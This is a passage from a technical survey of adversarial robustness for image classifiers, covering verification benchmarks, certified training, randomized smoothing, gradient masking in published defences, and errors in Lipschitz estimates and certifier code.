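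The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It tunes the slopes α of the lower lines to tighten the bounds and builds the constraints from each split into them. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The next two, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, solved 2,679 and 2,637.

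The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. "Solved" means it found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit, which was 100 seconds per image for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
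| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most units in a known state. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their attention layers contain products and exponentials that are hard to bound with linear functions, and the radius of 1/255 applies to every pixel. On the traffic signs, the tools solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved no image robust.

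The benchmark designers also removed many easy cases. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that basic linear bounds could already certify, so 80% understates the share of ordinary test images that a verifier could settle. On the remaining images, an entry that used linear bounds without splitting produced no proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 127.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result needs caution. ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark also leaves out nearly all images with counterexamples, so a faulty proof might go undetected.

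### Training networks that are easier to verify

Adversarial training makes a network hard to attack without making it easy to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network for each of five combinations of dataset and perturbation radius. They gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image, and it verified none of the first ten images for any of the five networks.

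Certified training addresses this by putting the verifier's bound into the loss. The loss that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. Interval propagation gives the lowest possible lead over each rival class, and the loss calculated from those leads is an upper bound:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \le \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y) \le L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Training the network to lower the upper bound keeps its intervals narrow. Surprisingly, this works better with loose interval bounds than with tighter linear bounds. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that the tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimize.

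Training on the interval bound alone costs a lot of accuracy, so later methods mix the two ends. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the main ones:

- **CROWN-IBP** uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final scores, then moves towards pure intervals during training.
- **SABR** runs PGD and propagates intervals only for a small box around the point it finds. The resulting loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but the network is less constrained.
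- **MTL-IBP** minimizes a weighted average, $\alpha L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{PGD}}$.

AD-CERT, a method by Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD loss in that average with one that trains the network to give perturbed images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the unperturbed ones. A separate verifier still produces the certificates after training, so an approximate loss doesn't make them less valid.

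The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations. The last row shows networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition, and the other rows are from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
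| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.2% / 27.8% |

The newer methods are clearly better than plain intervals at the small radii, but at 8/255 they have gained half a point of certified accuracy over a method from 2019. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods with equal budgets and also found little advantage at 8/255, where even the oldest method provides some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. SortNet, which uses a different, 1-Lipschitz architecture, does better at that radius, with 40.4% certified accuracy, but worse than the newer methods at the other two settings.

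The two MTL-IBP rows differ from each other as much as some of the methods do, which suggests that tuning matters a lot. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen's group instead held out a fifth of the training images for tuning, every method did worse. Published figures are therefore probably too high, though training on less data could explain some of the drop.

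What certified training clearly achieves is a narrow range for the true robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues measured both ends.

| Setting | Adversarially trained teacher, AutoAttack | AD-CERT, AutoAttack | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.8% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.4% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.0% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.2% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

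AD-CERT's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is between 35.8% and 36.7%, while its teacher's could be anywhere up to 42.0%. The narrower range comes with lower clean accuracy, 53.7% compared with the teacher's 73.6%.

Verifiers can time out even on these networks. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks, and 5% of the runs timed out. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255, with 60.3% certified accuracy and 14.3% timeouts, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The narrower version had 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% timeouts, so its true robust accuracy is at most 72.6%. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

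Longer time limits may not be the best use of computation. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same networks still performed best. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify.

### Classifiers with an easier distance

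For some other classifiers, the exact distance takes only modest computation.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. In ℓ2, the points equally far from two examples form a flat boundary halfway between them. If $x_i$ has the input's current label and $x_j$ has another, the distance from $x$ to the boundary between them is

$$\frac{\|x - x_j\|_2^2 - \|x - x_i\|_2^2}{2\,\|x_i - x_j\|_2}.$$

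Suppose there is a cat at (0, 0) and dogs at (4, 0) and (0, 6). For the input (1, 0), the formula gives (9 − 1)/8 = 1 for the first dog and (37 − 1)/12 = 3 for the second, so the distance is 1. With many cats, the altered input has to be closer to some dog than to every cat. Each dog then gives one convex quadratic program, and the smallest answer is the exact distance. The number of programs grows only in proportion to the number of training examples. Taking a vote among several neighbours makes the problem much harder, because many groups of neighbours could produce a new majority.

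A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether $x_1$ is above 3. Each leaf therefore covers a box, and we can find the distance to a box one feature at a time. For example, if a tree outputs B only when $x_1$ is above 3 and $x_2$ is above 1, the input (1, 0) has to change by 2 in the first feature and 1 in the second to reach that box. The distance is 2 in ℓ∞, about 2.24 in ℓ2, 3 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ0. The smallest distance to any leaf with a different label is the exact answer.

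A forest adds up the outputs of many trees, so each region is an overlap of one leaf from every tree, and the number of possible overlaps can grow exponentially with the number of trees. If each tree splits only once and the perturbation is limited in ℓ∞ norm, we can avoid enumerating these overlaps by finding the lowest contribution of each feature separately. Adding these contributions gives the exact worst score at any radius.

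Marro and Lombardi also mention classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm can either prove such a classifier robust at an input or find an adversarial example.

These models are a sensible choice for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns. On photographs, nearest neighbours and trees that work directly on pixels are much less accurate than neural networks. Running them on an encoder's features restores the accuracy, but the exact distance then applies to the features, not the image.

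## Certifying a radius by randomized smoothing

Verifiers analyse the units inside a network, which takes too much computation for most large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels the network outputs, so it can certify a radius for a network of any size or architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the network label each copy and returns the most common label. The share of copies with that label gives the certified radius.

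### The theorem

Call the original network the base classifier, $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give after we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Earlier work had proved smaller radii for such classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one that the vote probabilities alone can support. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the label of $g$ stays the same under every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

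$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With two classes, $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label can lose only so many votes. Suppose we know only that $f$ labels a share $p_A$ of the original cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

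$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes for "cat", and only a shift of 0.64 or more could cost it the majority.

For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no labels and the formula gives the exact distance. In the earlier example, with a score of 20 and weights of length 5, the formula gives 4 for every σ. For a deep network, the smoothed classifier may be more robust than the formula shows.

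The theorem also follows from a Lipschitz bound. The label of $f$ changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but the probability $p_c(x)$ of each label under noise changes gradually, because nearby inputs have similar distributions of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. At worst, this value falls for the top class and rises for the runner-up, both at the maximum rate, so the gap between them closes by 2/σ per unit. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives $R$. Averaging over noise therefore gives a Lipschitz bound, which the networks described earlier get by constraining their weights.

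### The procedure

The vote probabilities of a neural network have no practical formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Label a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and choose the most common label.
2. Label a new set of 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the chosen label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on that label's probability that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
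4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and σ times $\Phi^{-1}$ of the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set has to be new because the top label may have won the first vote partly by luck. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this procedure, with 100 copies in the first set and 10,000 in the second.

If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels about 9,090 of 10,000 copies "cat", the lower bound is about 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 could change 100 pixel values by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 values by 8.

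Step 4 assumes all the remaining probability belongs to a single other class. If the true probabilities were 0.7 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, the full formula would give a radius of 0.45, but the procedure could certify at most 0.26. Bounding the runner-up separately recovers some of the difference but uses up part of the permitted error. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes confidence intervals that reduce this drawback by treating the problem as if it typically had three to five classes.

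The number of samples also caps the radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the permitted error of 0.001. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. The cap is 1.6 with 10,000 copies and only 2.2 with a million. It applies even to a base classifier that gives every input the same label, although the true distance to a label change is then infinite.

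Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues predicted labels from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds per image, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can often make the classifier abstain by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius. The true majority label stays the same there, but the vote may be nearly tied.

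### Preparing the base classifier for noise

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. Networks trained without such noise label the noisy images badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise.

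*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead places a specially trained denoiser before an existing classifier. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier, so the theorem still holds. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, so the method has to match the two kinds of noise:

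1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step whose constant $\alpha_t$ satisfies $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8.
3. Apply the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Label the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

Denoising with a diffusion model raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 33% with the special denoiser to 71.1%, though the newer system also had a stronger classifier. Applying the diffusion model once worked better than using its usual many steps, which add fresh noise each time and can add details that belong to another class. A sampler that adds no fresh noise worked better than the single step, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

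Denoising still leaves an error equal to σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the classifier receives slightly unnatural images. Carlini and colleagues reduced the harm on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to leave out images that the denoiser has turned into something else. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the classifier on difficult images, made by adjusting the random noise in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and then denoising the result.

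### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail the classifier needs. The table gives the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, who used 10,000 copies per image. The columns after the first two show certified robust accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Unperturbed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
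| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three noise levels. They don't show that small label-changing perturbations exist.

The best noise level also differs between images. The theorem assumes that an image and its perturbed version get the same noise level, but a system that picks a level for each image might give them different ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with two votes. The first chooses the noise level and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image at that level and certifies a radius for the label. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system. The error probabilities add up, so each vote gets half of the permitted 0.001. They also checked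 their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The fine-tuned two-vote system is a compromise between fixed noise levels. On ImageNet, it certified 48.0% of images at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 52.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 37.4% and 24.0%. A fixed level is therefore better when the developer knows which radius matters. The two-vote system suits cases where both small and large radii matter, though it took about 60% longer to certify an image on CIFAR-10.

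### Features or votes

The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the network's features. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one whose features change abruptly under tiny perturbations. If a developer removes the noise and runs the same network once, the certificate no longer applies.

Stable features still help, because the classifier then gives the same label to more of the noisy copies. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) pretrain an encoder to give similar features to versions of one image at neighbouring noise levels and different features to other images. They then add a linear head and fine-tune the whole network on noisy images. The network needs no separate denoiser, but its certified radius is still computed by counting the labels it gives to noisy copies.

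*Beyond Classification* (2025) places a diffusion denoiser before a pretrained vision encoder and tests the combination with heads for several tasks. A certificate for one head's label does not cover another head's label, so each head needs its own vote. Averaging a feature over the noise makes the feature itself robust. The Lipschitz bound above applies to the average of any feature with values between 0 and 1, but not to the feature from a single noisy copy.

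### Certified accuracy by radius

The next two tables give certified robust accuracy in ℓ2, using the best noise level for each radius. The clean accuracy is for the model used at the smallest radius.

| ImageNet | Unperturbed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
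| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

| CIFAR-10 | Unperturbed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 75.0% | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
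| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 75.2% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The 2025 methods improve mainly at larger radii. The highest ImageNet figures are the least certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images. At radius 1.0, their method scores 64% and a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method scores 59%, a difference of five images.

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the smoothing method. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with a smaller, less accurate classifier, its certified accuracy was 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0, both more than ten points below the original results. Their own method had higher certified accuracy than this version at every radius.

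Their network is also much faster. With 10,000 copies, a smaller version certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the rerun of the 2022 method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification. Whether such a certificate is sound depends on how the method accounts for errors in the approximation.

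### Comparison with deterministic certificates

LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network described earlier, provides a deterministic comparison on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Certified robust accuracy | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| Copies of the image to classify | About 10,000 | 1 |
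| Guarantee for each image | Correct with at least 99.9% probability | Certain, apart from rounding errors |

Extra training data explains part of the gap, since Carlini and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset. But Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019 with a much smaller network trained only on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of smoothing depends on the radius. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, or about 0.42, while the fine-tuned smoothed system of Carlini and colleagues certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. At 36/255, or about 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. The smoothed system certifies 79.3% at 0.25 and therefore at least that share at 0.14, so either could be ahead.

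Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance requires many more samples. The claim about samples is overstated for typical images. In the example with 9,090 votes out of 10,000, lowering the permitted chance of error to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.64 to about 0.63, with no extra samples. With 100,000 copies, the same change lowers the cap on the radius from 1.9 to 1.8.

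A stronger objection to smoothing is the amount of computation it needs. Hu and colleagues note that this has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 images. A 1-Lipschitz network is therefore a better choice for a system that must certify every input in real time, if the network's lower accuracy is acceptable. If certification can take seconds or minutes, smoothing is better for large images and ℓ2 radii around 0.5 or more.

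### The limit for ℓ∞ in high dimension

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the perturbations Gaussian smoothing can certify from the vote probabilities form exactly an ℓ2 ball. By the norm conversion described earlier, an ℓ2 radius of $R$ gives an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$ for an input with $d$ values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.42/255 on ImageNet, which is less than half a step of pixel brightness.

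Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the sampling cap means σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Smoothing can still compete on small images at small radii. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, so the 65.5% of images that Carlini and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 are also certified at 2/255. This is about the same as the best verified networks in the previous section, although those were not pretrained on a larger dataset. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while the best deterministic methods certify 35–40% at 8/255.

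Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution need not weaken a certificate, because larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging an image from 56×56 to 224×224 pixels multiplies the square root of $d$ by four, but averaging each 4×4 block of pixels also cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the noise, which allows four times the ℓ2 radius and leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. This works only if the class is still recognizable from the averaged image. Most researchers use the same noise levels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, from 0.25 to 1, so they don't get this benefit.

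Another option is to reduce the number of directions that an adversary can use, as Awasthi and colleagues do with the projection described earlier.

The best type of noise can also depend on the norm. In a comparison of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists 59.4% certified accuracy for uniform noise and 38.8% for the better of two methods with Laplace noise. For ℓ∞, Sun and colleagues describe a two-stage method from 2024 that divides a fixed noise budget between its stages. They note that it can't freely adapt the noise to each input and doesn't extend to ℓ2.

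## Checking whether a reported distance is real

A measured distance is too large if the attack missed a smaller perturbation that changes the label. A certified distance can be too large because of a mistake in the proof or in the program that computed it. Both errors make a classifier look more robust than it is.

### How gradients mislead an attack

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks on a model fail even when small perturbations would change its label. The model's gradient can be flat, shattered or random.

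A flat gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. Suppose the correct class scores 2 points higher than any other class, and someone multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by 100. The labels and distances stay the same, but the lead grows to 200 points. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the other classes then round to zero, and so does the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss. An attack that uses the gradient of the raw scores avoids this problem.

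A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some step in the classifier is not smooth. For example, the point (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary of a linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. If the classifier rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, the score changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the boundary is still about 4 units away. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solve this by running the classifier as usual but replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient. Here the approximation can leave the input unchanged, so the attack gets the gradient (3, 4) and can reach the boundary.

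Random gradients come from classifiers that add noise or random transformations each time they run. Each gradient then reflects only one random draw, and averaging over 100 draws cuts the noise in the gradient to a tenth.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on these kinds of gradients. Leaving aside any adversarial training the defences added, adapted attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. The standard form kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, which was consistent with its developers' claims.

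### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Extra steps should help, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
- An attack that uses no gradients beats one that has full access to the model.
- Random sampling finds label-changing perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger radius barely increases the attack's success.
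- Accuracy stays high at a radius where it has to collapse. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then have a robust accuracy above 10%.

A model can have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize treating the list of signs as a sufficient test, because it does not cover every case.

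### The multi-resolution ensemble

A false result can look convincing, as with the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which was meant to produce robust features without adversarial training. The classifier receives four copies of each image together, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the whole network label a dog as a car, many of the intermediate features remain dog-like.

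CrossMax combines these predictions in three steps. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes a middling score for each class, such as the third highest across the layers. This prevents one badly fooled layer from deciding the label.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the classifier with AutoAttack and reported robust accuracy close to the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and above them on CIFAR-100. Perturbations against it also looked to a person like the target class, which is common in robust models. They proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually look meaningful will also be robust.

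In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the released code and attacked it again. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as first reported | about 72% | about 48% |
| AutoAttack, repeated on the retrained models | 61.8% | 47.9% |
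| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Best adapted attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first evaluation failed because both the randomness and CrossMax masked the gradients. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes that would trap a gradient search. Holding the random draws fixed made the loss much smoother. To get around CrossMax, they computed perturbations against a version that averaged the layers' predictions instead. Those perturbations cut the full defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over many random draws, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it further.

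An existing test would have shown that the attack was weak. The test retrains the network's last layer so that every input has a label-changing perturbation nearby, then counts how many of these perturbations the attack finds. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

The corrected figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so each could be off by about six points, which is far too little to make the original claim true. They do not cover the larger models behind the 72% figure or the versions with added adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 78% and 51%, because those models were not public. The result refutes the idea that meaningful-looking perturbations are good evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

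In the first version of their report, the attackers used perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit because they measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort discovered the error. For the corrected version, the attackers saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

### A small gain that disappeared

Masking can also make a robust model look more robust than it is. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that removes small variations of the features around their means. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench, the modified network has 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the original has 42.67%. A better attack, which used a smooth approximation of the added step, reduced the modified network's accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% that the original keeps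 under the best known attack on it.

So the apparent gain of 2.1 points under AutoAttack became a loss of 0.4 points. Nearly all the robustness came from the adversarial training, and the added step mainly made AutoAttack less effective.

### CLEVER: an estimated lower bound

If attacks can miss small perturbations, it is tempting to estimate a lower bound without using an attack. Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER that does this by estimating the local Lipschitz constant:

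1. Pick 1,024 random points around the input, calculate the gradient of the margin at each one, and record the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a distribution that has a maximum possible value to the 500 recorded norms. Use that maximum as the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the margin by the constant.

With a margin of 20 and an estimated Lipschitz constant of 5, the estimated distance is 20/5 = 4. But if the slope reaches 10 in a narrow region that the samples missed, the margin can fall to zero within a distance of 2, so the true distance may be only half the estimate.

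Such errors occurred in Weng and colleagues' own tests. A valid lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful perturbation, but on Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score exceeded it for up to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other ImageNet networks the figure was at most 4%, and in the ℓ∞ norm it was zero. Weng and colleagues report that the excess was usually small.

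*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a far larger error. If a network first rounds its input to 256 levels, almost every sampled gradient is zero, and the CLEVER score wrongly indicates extreme robustness, with no sign of a problem. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They used the same remedy as Athalye and colleagues, ignoring the rounding when calculating gradients. With that correction, rounding the colours or compressing the image no longer raised the score. The remedy works only if the user knows which step masks the gradient, and the result is still an estimate.

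Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but it estimates how often the network assigns a given label to noisy copies of the input, and this frequency has a valid confidence bound for any network. The steepest slope of an unknown function has no such bound, because the samples can always miss a steep region that is small enough.

### Lipschitz constants that are too small

If the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is too low, the network's certified radii are too large. The bound usually comes from the layers' spectral norms. Of the two common ways to compute a spectral norm, one approaches it from below and the other from above.

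Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by $M^\top M$, and measures how much the matrix $M$ stretches the result. No vector can stretch by more than the spectral norm, so the answer is never too high and is usually slightly too low. Gram iteration instead replaces the matrix with its own product:

$$A_0 = M, \qquad A_{k+1} = A_k^\top A_k, \qquad \|M\|_2 \le \|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

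The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest one. Each product squares the singular values, which makes the largest dominate the sum. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2, the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
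| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Stopping power iteration early underestimates a layer's Lipschitz constant, which inflates the certified radius. These errors multiply across layers, so an estimate that is 1% too low in each of 30 layers makes the radius 35% too large. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proved that every step of Gram iteration gives an upper bound, so stopping it early only makes the radius smaller than necessary. In the paper's test, Gram iteration converged in under 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

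### Flaws in a published certifier

A correct theorem does not protect against errors in the code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published program for GloRo, the training method with an extra class described earlier:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a tiny constant during power iteration. In layers with very small weights, this constant made the estimated norm far too low.
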